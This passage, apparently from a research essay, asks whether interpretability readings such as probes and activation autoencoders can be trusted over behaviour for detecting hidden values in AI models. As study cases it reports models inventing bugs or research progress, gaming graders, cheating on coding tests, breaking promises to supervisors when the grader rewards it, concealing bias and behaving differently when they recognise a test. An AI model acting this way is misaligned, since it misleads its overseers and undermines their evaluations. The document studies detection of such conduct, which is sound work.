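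The 29 percent of unaltered runs in which Sonnet did not mention a test are also informative. There were about 52 of them, and none involved blackmail. If Sonnet had truly not recognised the test in those runs, and if deletion only removes recognition, the blackmail rate in them should have been about 7 percent, as it was after deletion. The probability of seeing no cases in 52 runs would then be

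(1 − 13/180)⁵² ≈ 0.02

This treats the runs as independent, although they came from only six prompts. One possible explanation is that Sonnet recognised the test in many of those runs without saying so, as the researchers suspect happens in general. Another is that the deletion did more than remove recognition.

The second explanation is plausible because the deleted words have other uses. In another of Anthropic's case studies, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and decided to invent one. "Fake" dominated the lens's output while the model considered whether to go through with it, and seems to have reflected the model's own dishonesty. If the same is true of "fake" in Sonnet 4.5, deleting it could weaken the model's sense that an action is dishonest as well as its suspicion of a test.

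A test can also make a model look worse than it is. An auditing agent gave Claude Opus 4.5 made-up search results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and released unsafe models. Opus ignored the results and reported invented research progress, which made it look as if it was covering up for its developer. While it read the results, the lens listed "fake", "injection" and "fraud". This suggests that Opus thought the results were a prompt injection, which is text planted to manipulate an AI system. That would explain why it left out the allegations, but not why it invented the progress.

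Single words are easy to misread, however. When Opus 4.6 silently corrected a tool's wrong output, the lens listed "hiding" before the output had arrived. The researchers trace the word to the system prompt, which had described tool calls as private, but on its own it might suggest a plan to deceive.

The paper also tests the lens on a model organism that a behavioural test had failed to expose. Other researchers had trained the model on documents about cheating in programming tasks, then on the tasks themselves, where it learned to cheat. After later safety training, it behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in longer coding tasks. Anthropic gave this model and three earlier versions 40 ordinary coding requests and counted words such as "secretly" and "trick" in the lens's output at the start of each reply.

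These words were essentially absent in the version trained without the documents and common in the others. Safety training reduced but did not remove them, so the lens detected a problem that the chat-like tests missed. But the words were already common in the version trained only on the documents, before any practice at cheating, so the lens may have detected knowledge about cheating as much as a tendency to cheat.

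For the model trained to please reward models, the lens listed "reward" or "bias" even when someone asked the model for 17 times 23. It never listed either word for a version without the hidden goal. The logit lens listed neither word. But the researchers knew which two words to count. An auditor who didn't would have had to notice them among more common entries such as "chat" and "assistant".

### How laboratories use internal readings

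Anthropic now includes internal readings in its decisions about new models. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about grading, which the model does not always put into words. It also reports that when Mythos 5 takes reckless actions to achieve a user's goal, its activations indicate that it is aware of breaking the rules. Karvonen and colleagues would consider any causal conclusion from such a reading only suggestive.

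Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 states suspicions of being tested far more often than earlier models, and that its activations largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour have so far been modest. In the formula above, a is high but m₁ and m₀ appear to be close. That is reassuring, though it depends on how well researchers can estimate m₀ when the model recognises so many tests. Suppression experiments are one way to estimate it, and another Anthropic system card has a section on them.

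Computing demands limit which tools a laboratory can use, and how often. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider NLAs impractical for reading every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, or for use throughout the training of a commercial model. Probes and SAEs need less computation and might work at that scale. The researchers still plan to use NLAs to check for unstated evaluation awareness in future audits before release.

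In December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team no longer aims mainly for a full understanding of how neural networks work. It now concentrates on research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including ways to detect misbehaviour that a model does not put into words. It also investigates incidents, such as cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier, and recommends trying simple methods, such as prompting and reading the model's reasoning, before developing new tools.

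One reason for the change at Anthropic is that models' text may be becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a model can solve a problem without writing out its steps, a transcript that shows no bad motives is weaker evidence that the model had none. This ability doesn't necessarily mean that the model is hiding its motives.

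This could make internal readings more useful by comparison, though not more accurate. Karvonen and colleagues found that activations added nothing to the transcript for Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-8B, but the result may not hold for models that leave more of their reasoning unwritten.

Better readings cannot replace realistic tests either. In the Sonnet 4.5 system card, Anthropic argues that even a perfect understanding of how a model behaves in contrived scenarios would not be enough to predict its real-world behaviour. Researchers would also need to watch it act normally in a fully realistic scenario, with stakes as high as any it will face in use.

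## Can an internal reading be more trustworthy than the behaviour used to check it?

An internal reading can be more trustworthy than the behaviour researchers check it against, but agreement between the two cannot show this. Researchers need some other reason to trust the reading over the behaviour when the two conflict.

### The circularity objection

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request, but a probe for preference gives the request a high score. Either the model favours the request despite refusing it, or the probe is wrong. Sceptics argue that nobody can tell which:

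1. Researchers fit the probe to labels that come from behaviour, such as the model's choices.
2. They test the probe by comparing its scores with more behaviour.
3. Agreement in these comparisons is no evidence of which is right when the probe and the behaviour disagree.
4. Therefore, nobody can know that the probe is right when it disagrees with behaviour.

Suppose the probe matches the model's choices on 900 of 1,000 tasks. This 90 percent match could mean that the choices reflect the model's values perfectly and the probe is wrong about the other 100 tasks, or that the probe is perfect and the model chose against its values on those 100.

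Gilg and colleagues fitted their preference probe to labels taken from Gemma's choices, but not every internal reading is made this way. Sofroniew and colleagues built their emotion vectors from stories, and natural language autoencoders (NLAs) learn by reconstructing activations. Even a probe fitted to choices can be more accurate than the choices themselves, because random errors partly cancel out over thousands of examples. In the same way, a line fitted to scattered points can be closer to the true values than most of the points are.

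Consistent errors in the labels don't cancel out. If a model refuses harmful requests only because it recognises that it is being tested, and every label comes from a test, the probe will learn to predict refusals in tests. The objection is therefore strong for the kind of error that safety researchers worry about most.

The premise about testing is incomplete, because some experiments do more than compare scores with behaviour. For example, researchers can steer a model's choices, or make a test more realistic to see whether a reading changes. The premise about agreement is correct, but the conclusion follows only if agreement is the only evidence available.

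### Why behaviour is hard to label

Behaviour also needs interpretation, so it is not as firm a standard as the objection assumes. One example is strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to make someone believe something false in order to achieve some outcome. To test a detector for it, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, argue that the field lacks such examples.

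A habit can look like deliberate deception. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden, may be trying to mislead its owner or may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining in the same way when the owner acts sceptical, it is probably acting from habit.

In one experiment, researchers rewarded a language model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities but penalised it for mentioning nationality in its summaries. It learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. The model might have planned to conceal its bias, or training might only have given it a habit of describing applicants of some nationalities harshly, and the summaries could be the same in both cases.

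Role-play makes it even harder to label answers as honest or dishonest. In one prompt from MASK, a test of honesty, the model plays an agent guarding secret documents, and the president asks whether they are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely assured the president that they were, but it also narrated its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. MASK would label this answer dishonest, although writing a character who lies is not itself lying. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini to guess the job of the person who wrote such prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher, but it seldom did so for prompts from real applications.

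A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and it then said so to users. When told to stop role-playing, it rarely went back to its real identity unless the original prompt had told it to *pretend* to be Qwen. They conclude that simply telling Gemini it was Qwen probably changed its belief about itself, in which case its false answer was honest.

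To label any of these cases, researchers have to know what the model believes and wants. If we know any two of a system's beliefs, desires and actions, we can often infer the third. For example, we can usually guess what an animal wants, so if a hungry dog walks past food, we can infer that it probably hasn't noticed the food. A language model's beliefs and desires are both uncertain, so a refusal could mean that the model dislikes the task, suspects a test or thinks its instructions forbid the task.

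Researchers who train a known belief into a model must still check that the model really holds it. A detector that does well on labels based on a model's written reasoning may detect only the deception that the model writes about.

Probes are attractive partly because researchers can use them without understanding how the model works, but *gerard boxo's shortform* argues that this only moves the difficulty from using the probe to validating it. Anyone can fit a deception probe to a few examples, but showing that it detects deception requires knowing why the model acted as it did. If researchers prompt a model to deceive, the probe may detect traces of the prompt rather than deception. They also need scores from many harmless models to know what counts as a high score, and those models may write in different styles or at different lengths.

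The post therefore accepts probes for tasks where people can judge the text themselves, such as detecting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), but not yet for detecting hidden deception. A commenter replies that using a tool nobody can check in real conditions is scary but probably reduces risk a little. That is a reasonable argument for using a probe as one of several warning signs, but as Smith and colleagues point out, a developer would need stronger justification to pause a model's release because of a probe.

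### From clear cases to disputed ones

Researchers might avoid disputed labels by fitting a probe only to clear cases and hoping it also works on unclear ones. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, tried this with Llama-3.3-70B. They fitted probes either to contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive or to simple role-plays, then tested them in more realistic settings. Smith and colleagues accept that such probes may generalise to strategic deception, but argue that nobody can yet test whether they do, because the necessary labelled examples are missing.

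Probes for truth show how this approach can fail. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes an early probe trained on affirmative statements. It failed on negated ones, so it had not learned a general notion of truth. Researchers later found two directions, one that tracks truth in general and another that depends on whether the statement contains a negation. Researchers could detect the failure only because they knew which negated statements were true, and nobody has comparable knowledge of a model's hidden values.

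When a reading and the behaviour disagree, they may also be measuring different things. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models can reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. A probe for statements the model represents as false may have nothing to detect in such a reply, even if it detects every lie.

Neuroscientists have had similar trouble with brain scans. *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition* reports that classifiers can identify details as specific as the word or picture a person is perceiving, but that there was little evidence they work with new experimental designs or new groups of people.

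### Activity that accompanies a state

An internal signal can always accompany a state and still be poor evidence of it. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, calls the mistaken step reverse inference. Researchers know that a brain region is active when people use language, see it active during a new task, and conclude that the new task involves language. The conclusion is safe only if the region is seldom active otherwise. In symbols, with S for the state and A for the activity,

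P(S given A) = P(A given S)·P(S) / [ P(A given S)·P(S) + P(A given not S)·P(not S) ]

Poldrack applied this to Broca's area, a brain region associated with language, using a database of imaging studies. The region was active in 166 of 869 comparisons that involved language (19 percent) and in 199 of 2,353 that did not (8 percent). If a task has a 50 percent chance of involving language, seeing the region active raises that chance only to 69 percent. The odds increase by a factor of 2.3, which statisticians conventionally call weak evidence. The factor was 4.5 for a much smaller part of the region, so a more specific signal can be more informative.

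Rare states are harder to infer from a probe. Suppose a probe for a hidden motive is active in 95 percent of conversations where the motive is present and 5 percent of those where it is absent. If 1 conversation in 100 involves the motive, the motive is present in about 16 percent of the conversations where the probe is active. This calculation depends on the 5 percent figure, which researchers can measure only with conversations they know to be free of the motive, so they face the labelling problem again.

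Poldrack also notes that inferences from behaviour have the same weakness, because different mental processes can produce the same behaviour. This weakness is therefore a reason to check how often either signal, internal or behavioural, appears without the value, but not a reason to prefer behaviour to internal readings in general.

### Evidence that does not depend on matching labels

Unsupervised tools, such as sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and NLAs, are trained without behavioural labels. This avoids one limitation of probes, which can detect only what the researcher thought to label. Friedman and Duede mention a model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Probes gave very different results when researchers labelled squares as "black" or "white" than when they labelled them by whose turn it was.

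But a researcher still has to name an SAE's features and check what an NLA writes. SAEs also depend on their training text. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which a refusal feature found with chat data did not carry over to web text. Unsupervised training avoids fitting a tool to misleading behaviour, but researchers usually need behaviour or known facts to validate the result.

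Interventions are stronger evidence. Their results usually appear in behaviour too, but researchers are no longer just checking whether scores match labels.

An intervention can also address a disputed case directly, such as the earlier one in which a model refuses a request the probe scores highly. If the model favours the request but refuses because it suspects a test, suppressing that suspicion should make it accept, whereas it should keep refusing if the probe is wrong. A single result may still have several explanations, as in the suppression experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

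Combining interventions can rule out some of these explanations. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on a region in both halves of a mouse's brain that is active before a planned movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced both, activity did not recover before the mouse had to move. Together, the results suggest that either side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which silencing one side alone would not have shown.

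Smith and colleagues suggest another test that doesn't require labelling individual lies. Two equally capable models play a game in which lying sometimes pays off, and one of them also gets a lie detector. If the detector works, that player should win more than half the time. The researchers warn that a detector could help its player win by picking up some feature of the game rather than lies, and that it would have to do better than reading the players' written reasoning.

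### What thermometers had to overcome

Scientists once had the same problem with temperature. Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how they tested thermometers when they had none already shown to be accurate. They started from bodily sensation, trusting early instruments because the readings rose when things felt hotter.

Sensation was a poor standard, though. If you put one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then both in lukewarm water, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. Scientists came to trust the thermometer over sensation, even though they had first trusted it because it agreed with sensation. Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. Researchers start from an imperfect position and use the results to correct it, as The HPS Podcast explains in an episode with him. The history of thermometers therefore shows that a measure can correct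 the standard it came from.

This required not only agreement with sensation but also fixed points, such as the boiling point of water, that always occur at the same temperature. Even then, thermometers could give different readings between those points. NYU lecture notes on *Inventing Temperature* compare thermometers that all read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water. When a mercury thermometer read 50, an alcohol one read 44 and a water one read 26. To find out which was right, scientists needed to know how each liquid expands as it warms, but measuring that requires a thermometer.

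In the 1840s, the physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed, which did not require knowing the true temperature. For much higher furnace temperatures, scientists compared different methods instead. The potter Josiah Wedgwood had estimated these temperatures from how much clay shrank. According to the NYU notes, Chang argues that each rival method was as poorly established as Wedgwood's. Their main strength was that they agreed with each other.

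Such agreement is good evidence only if the methods tend to make different mistakes. In the example of the hidden motive, a second probe with the same accuracy and independent errors would raise the probability from 16 percent to about 78 percent if both probes were active. If the second probe always made the same mistakes as the first, the probability would stay at 16 percent. Two probes fitted to the same choices may make nearly the same mistakes. An NLA, a steering experiment and a behavioural test are more likely to make different ones.

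Values also have no obvious reference point like boiling water, which can be used to calibrate a thermometer. A default assistant's preference for harmless tasks is a fairly clear case to check a reading against, but that preference can reverse when the model plays another character. Temperature also turned out to be a single quantity, and a value may not be. Kocielnik and colleagues found separate directions for what models said about risk and how they played risky games, so two readings of "attitude to risk" could disagree because they measure different things.

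Psychologists have a related way of working without a perfect standard. As *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) explains, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that a concept such as a personality trait gets its meaning from a network of relations to other concepts and to things people can observe. No single measure is then decisive. Building the network is the hard part. For a model's value, it might link an internal reading to choices, advice, effort and self-reports, but some of the expected links have already failed to appear. For instance, the models that consistently preferred certain outcomes did not write better essays to bring them about.

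### What would make a value real?

Whether behaviour should settle what a model values depends partly on what a value is. If values are dispositions to act, a model has a value to the extent that it would act on it across situations. Smith and colleagues treat beliefs and desires this way, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett. On this view, an internal reading predicts how the model would behave in all possible situations, and that behaviour determines whether the reading is right. The reading could still be more accurate than any actual test of behaviour, because a test covers only a few situations and the model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

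A disposition may also have no clear internal counterpart. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays a certain kind of attack because its search keeps finding such moves, although no part of the program represents that attack. If a model's values are like this, a probe might find nothing even though the model reliably acts on them.

If values are instead internal states that cause actions, behaviour is only indirect evidence of them. A model could have a value it never acts on because it never gets a safe opportunity to, and an internal reading might detect that value even though it doesn't show in any observed behaviour.

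But researchers then need to say which internal states count as values. Friedman and Duede explain that researchers who take this approach usually list the features of a belief or desire and look for a representation that has them. In their example, a desire must have content, have causal effects, and dispose the system to act in ways that would bring about what it desires. Behaviour is therefore part of this definition too, since a direction in the activations that would never affect any action would not count as a desire.

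The two accounts agree about most practical cases, including a model that would act on a bad value only if nobody were watching. They disagree about systems like the chess program, which acts as if it had a goal it does not represent. Both accounts also allow for inactive values. A model may store a value in its weights that does not appear in its activations until a relevant situation comes up, just as a sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France.

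### Does interpretability need behaviour?

Friedman and Duede argue that researchers should study a model's behaviour across many contexts before looking for beliefs or desires in its activations. In their example from neuroscience, researchers had studied how certain fish respond to electrical signals covering a wide area. They then watched the fish hunt and learned that prey produce signals covering a smaller area. When they applied signals like these, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

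Friedman and Duede doubt that probes can separate mental states that differ mainly in how they respond to context. For example, a person can believe a claim or merely accept it, treating it as true for practical purposes. A belief should change with the evidence, while acceptance can also change with what is at stake. A probe fitted to true and false sentences would not distinguish belief from acceptance.

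They prefer studies such as one that recorded models' stated views on issues like banning single-use plastics, and their actions, for example choosing disposable or reusable cutlery. Both changed after the models read or debated more about the topic. The researchers could detect this without looking inside the models.

This is a good argument against fitting a probe in one narrow setting and calling the result a belief or a value. It is a weaker argument against internal readings themselves, because researchers can also take readings while they vary the evidence and the stakes. Gilg and colleagues did something similar when they tested their probe on several personas. Friedman and Duede accept that work on a model's internal mechanisms is worth pursuing, but think it should not be the largest part of the research.

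Friedman and Duede also recommend severe tests, meaning tests that a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail. A behavioural test may not be severe if the model recognises that it is being tested, so internal readings of evaluation awareness can help researchers judge behavioural tests.

Lee and colleagues go further and argue that interpretability can itself be a way of evaluating models, provided that its claims meet scientific standards. The claims should be falsifiable, reproducible on inputs unlike those used to find them, and able to predict what the model will do in new conditions.

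They illustrate the problem with a model that translates English into Spanish and must choose a grammatical gender for "doctor". Suppose every doctor in its training data is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that leads the model to write the masculine form might detect either doctors or men, and only detecting doctors would be evidence of bias. All the training examples fit both explanations. A sentence about a female doctor would distinguish the two, because only a neuron that detects doctors should respond.

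This example suggests how researchers could escape the circularity objection. They can look for a new case where competing interpretations of a reading predict different results, instead of collecting more cases where the predictions are the same. Lee and colleagues judge that none of four common families of methods yet meets all three standards:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
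|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Models built to use concepts that experts name | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Maps of which words a model attends to | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

The "yes" for the reproducibility of probes seems generous for probes of values, because Gilg and colleagues' probes carried over only partly from one persona to another.

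## What evidence would show that internal readings are more reliable?

The best evidence would be correct predictions from internal readings in cases where behavioural tests and self-reports are wrong. Matching past behaviour is not enough, so each prediction must be about something nobody has measured yet, and the result must be able to prove it wrong.

Internal readings are more reliable if, on their own, they predict a model's behaviour better than the transcript or self-reports do. Incremental validity is a lower bar, because it only requires that adding the readings improves predictions made from the transcript and self-reports. A reading could meet this lower bar and still be the least accurate of the three measures.

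### Predicting later behaviour

Researchers could record a model's activations, behaviour and self-reports, then use them to predict its behaviour on different tasks weeks later. It would favour internal readings if adding the activations clearly improved the predictions, and count against them if it did not. Karvonen and colleagues found no improvement when they compared three activation tools with the transcript alone.

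The measures have to come from separate conversations, because one can influence another. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports that several models rarely deferred to the user just after answering a questionnaire about themselves, but often did when the questionnaire was in a separate conversation. Using a single conversation would have made the self-reports look more accurate than they were.

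Consistent answers also don't show that a self-report predicts behaviour. In the same paper, models answered a standard personality questionnaire about as consistently as people do, but the correlation between their answers and their behaviour was only 0.06 to 0.07.

### Predicting interventions

If a reading has found something the model uses, researchers should be able to say in advance what will happen when they change it. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, tried this with models that abandon a correct answer when a user objects. Before collecting any data, they set a bar for a usable direction. It had to separate the cases where a model switched to a wrong answer from those where it held firm, with an AUROC of at least 0.70, and do clearly better than with shuffled labels. They then deleted the direction in three models:

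| Model | Did the direction pass? | Change in rate of switching to a wrong answer | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes (0.778) | −4.8 points | −8.3 to −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Barely (0.710) | +1.4 points | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | No | −2.1 points | −5.9 to +2.1 |

Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that the quality of a probe predicts whether its direction affects behaviour. Three models are too few to establish this, and the interval for the smallest model's effect includes the effect found in Qwen2.5-7B. The same design could give a clear answer if it tested many more directions. If directions that met the threshold for probe quality had no more effect than those that didn't, that would be evidence against the readings' reliability.

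Registering predictions in advance also makes failed predictions visible. Aamir and Bin Adil predicted that objections would change more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right in models of every size. This was true of the small models, but by seven to eight billion parameters the two numbers were about equal.

The predictions should also cover what an intervention will leave unchanged. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, built one steering vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and one for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. They scored every reply from 0 to 1 for each kind of reasoning. Prompting a model to use one framework raised that framework's score and lowered the other's, and the two changes differed by 0.75 to 1 point. The vectors moved both scores alike.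 In all three models, the difference between the vectors' effects was reliably below 1/12 of a point, the smallest difference Xu and Sun had decided in advance to count as useful.

The two vectors sometimes produced the same reply word for word. Most of what they had in common resembled a general request to apply some ethical framework. A researcher who scored only Kantian reasoning could have mistaken the first vector for a representation of Kantian values.

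Even a vector with the expected effects may not be the one the model normally uses. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that infinitely many directions at a layer can change behaviour in the same way. Successful steering therefore supports a reading most strongly when researchers found the direction by a method other than steering and predicted its effect beforehand.

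### New personas, languages and training

Researchers could fit a probe to a model's default persona in English, freeze it, and then test it in Hindi, on other personas and after further training. The frozen probe should predict behaviour in each setting about as well as a new probe fitted there. A constant score would not be enough to show success, because the model's values may differ between settings. If researchers have to refit the probe to fresh behaviour every time, they learn little from it beyond what the behaviour already showed.

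Gilg and colleagues' preference probe only partly passed this test because its predictions for one persona often resembled another persona's preferences. Further training is a harder test because it can change what a representation does, as it did with Berg and Kaiser's valence vector. Training a model against a reading can also make the reading less informative.

### Agreement between measures

Two measures of the same value should agree with each other more than with measures of different values. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) introduced a table for checking this in psychological tests. The table requires at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods.

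Suppose researchers measure honesty and caution in 50 models, using a probe and a behavioural test for each. These invented correlations show a good result:

| | Honesty, probe | Caution, probe | Honesty, behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution, probe | 0.40 | | |
| Honesty, behaviour | **0.60** | 0.20 | |
| Caution, behaviour | 0.15 | **0.55** | 0.35 |

The bold numbers are correlations between two measures of the same value. They are well above zero, and higher than the correlations between different values, whether the methods differ (0.20 and 0.15) or are the same (0.40 and 0.35). Campbell and Fiske add that the traits should relate to each other in the same way whichever method measures them, which researchers can check only with three or more traits.

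Suppose the two probes correlated at 0.80 instead of 0.40. The honesty probe's readings would then predict the caution probe's readings better than they predict honest behaviour. Both probes might be responding to something else, such as how formal the text is.

Real measures often fail this way. Campbell and Fiske discuss a study of schoolchildren that measured honesty and courtesy through ratings by classmates and a word-association test. The classmates' ratings of honesty and courtesy correlated at 0.74, but the two measures of honesty correlated at only 0.12. The self-ratings that Martorell and Bianchi collected from language models failed similarly. A self-rating of one state usually matched the probe for a different state more closely than the probe for the same state. The four probes had different directions, with a median overlap of only 0.26, where 1 would mean identical or exactly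 opposite.

A probe can fail the comparison with other values even if it is perfectly accurate. Suppose a probe for good service in restaurant reviews gives 1 point for good service and half a point for good food. Every review with good service scores at least 1 and every other review scores at most 0.5, so the probe separates the two groups perfectly. But its score still changes with the food.

In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) found this problem in real probes. The probes scored how a review described the service, and the training reviews usually described the service and the food as both good or both bad. On one model, the probes had nearly the same accuracy, but changing only a review's opinion of the food moved their scores by anywhere from 54 to 83 percent of the gap between good and bad service. The effect was much smaller when the training reviews did not link food and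 service. Researchers could similarly test a probe that detects harmful requests by adding words about crime to harmless requests.

Behavioural tests need the same scrutiny. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often agreed only weakly. Whether an AI judge scored the answers predicted how closely two benchmarks agreed better than whether they were meant to measure the same thing.

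One benchmark for social bias asks questions such as who is strong, given only that Maria and John go to the gym together. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. Models' accuracy on this benchmark was more closely related to their scores on reasoning benchmarks than to their scores on other bias benchmarks, probably because a model can choose "John" through poor reasoning as well as through bias. If a good probe for bias gave different results from this benchmark, the error might therefore be in the benchmark.

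### When the measures disagree

The most informative cases are those where an internal reading and a behavioural test give different results and later evidence shows which was right. For example, the model might later do in real use what the reading predicted, or a developer might find the training data that caused the behaviour. Such evidence can supply some of the confidently labelled examples that Smith and colleagues found lacking.

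Suppose the reading and the behavioural test disagree on 100 of 1,000 models, and later evidence settles 40 of these disagreements. If the reading was right in 28 and the test in 12, that is good evidence for the reading. If the two were equally likely to be right, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2 percent of the time. The reverse split would be equally good evidence for the test.

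But the 40 settled cases must be a fair sample. A hidden value is easier to confirm than to rule out, because one clear act can reveal it, while good behaviour is only weak evidence that it is absent. And if researchers investigate only the models that the reading flags, they will find values that the test missed but not values that the reading missed. They should choose disagreements at random, both where only the reading flags a model and where only the test does, and investigate them equally thoroughly.

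### How much to trust an alarm

When few models have a value, most of the models a reading flags for it can be false alarms. Suppose 1 model in 100 has a hidden value, and a reading flags 90 percent of the models that have it and 5 percent of the models that don't. Among 10,000 models, the reading would flag 90 of the 100 that have the value and 495 of the 9,900 that don't. Only 90 of the 585 flagged models, or about 15 percent, would have the value.

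Researchers then run a behavioural test that flags 80 percent of models with the value and wrongly flags 10 percent of models without it. If its errors are independent of the reading's, it flags 72 of the 90 models that the reading flagged correctly and about 50 of the 495 that the reading flagged wrongly. About 59 percent of the models that both measures flag have the value.

The gain shrinks if the two measures make the same mistakes. For example, both might wrongly flag a model that talks a lot about grading but doesn't care about its score. The next table varies only how many of the reading's false alarms the test repeats.

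| Share of the reading's false alarms that the test repeats | Chance that the value is present when both raise an alarm |
|---|---|
| 10% (independent errors) | 59% |
| 30% | 33% |
| 50% | 23% |
| 80% | 15% |

In the last row, the test flags 80 percent of the models that the reading has flagged, whether or not they have the value, so a flag from the test adds no evidence beyond the reading. Researchers can only find out which row applies by running both measures on the same harmless models.

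They also need many such models. If a reading flags 5 of 100 harmless models, its actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 2 to 11 percent. In the example, about 30 percent of alarms would be correct at the low end of that range and about 8 percent at the high end.

### A strong behavioural rival

Researchers should compare internal readings with the best behavioural tests, because outperforming a simple questionnaire would show little. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the strongest, which tests whether a model does what users and developers want or what it thinks its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers, for example during training. Both motives usually lead to the same behaviour, so internal readings are meant to reveal this kind of difference.

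The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents said that the grader rewards single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. For the other, they said the reverse. The measure is

gap = (rate of single quotes when the grader prefers them) − (rate of single quotes when leadership prefers them)

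If the first copy used single quotes in 80 percent of its programs and the second in 30 percent, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. The documents had to give the grader and leadership opposite preferences, because a model that knew only what the grader liked might assume that everyone else liked it too. Putting the preferences in a prompt could have made the model suspect it was being tested.

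Højmark and colleagues applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from one training run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then either keep its promise or break it to finish the job. A late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty. With the preferences reversed, it did so 9 percent of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The late version's honesty depended much more than the early version's on what it believed the grader rewarded, and the researchers found this without reading any activations.

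The method was also tested on models with known tendencies. Three models were each trained to please a different party: the user, the grader or leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each model favoured. On three other sets of tasks, however, it showed the user-pleasing model slightly favouring the grader. The method also worked on a model that another organisation, Redwood Research, had trained to cheat on programming tests. The average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

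The method has weaknesses too. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust the training extensively to make it work reliably, so a gap of zero in a new model could simply mean that the documents failed to change its beliefs. The extra training also produces a different model from the one under study, and more capable models might detect that their beliefs have been altered.

Internal readings of related properties already exist. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found signs in Claude Opus 4.8's activations that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. A model can be aware of its grader and still do what the user wants, so this is not yet a measure of reward-seeking. A fair test would apply internal readings and the behavioural method to the same models, which would be new to both methods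 but have known tendencies, and compare how well each method ranked them. If they did equally well, internal readings might still be worth using because they would take less work. The behavioural method needed 36 newly trained copies of each version of o3 to compare four authorities on three features of coding style.

### A decisive study

One large study could combine most of these tests. It might use 200 versions of open models from several developers and measure three values, such as favouring the grader over the user, hiding mistakes and favouring a particular company. Half of the models would get only ordinary training. One team would implant a value in the other half and keep the list of implanted values secret. The team would do this during normal assistant training, because models given a value through a short burst of extra training can be unusually easy to audit.

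A second team would prepare three files on each model:

- **Behaviour:** transcripts of ordinary tasks, along with the results of the best behavioural tests, including Højmark and colleagues' method.
- **Self-report:** answers to direct questions and longer interviews, all from separate conversations.
- **Activations:** probe scores and the outputs of tools such as natural language autoencoders, with brief explanations but no quotations from the transcripts.

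Before seeing the 200 models, this team would use other models to choose its probes, layers and thresholds, then publish those choices and the planned analysis. Internal readings involve so many choices that researchers could otherwise find a good result by trying enough of them. In their study of motives, Wu and Shi similarly registered their decision rule and layers, then repeated the measurements with new simulated respondents. Every result was within 0.02 of the pilot's.

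The study would randomly assign judges, who would be people and AI agents, to five groups. Three groups would each see a different kind of file, one would see behaviour and self-reports, and one would see everything. All groups would have the same amount of time and computing power. Each judge would estimate the probability that a model will do something specific in later tasks, such as hide a mistake from a customer.

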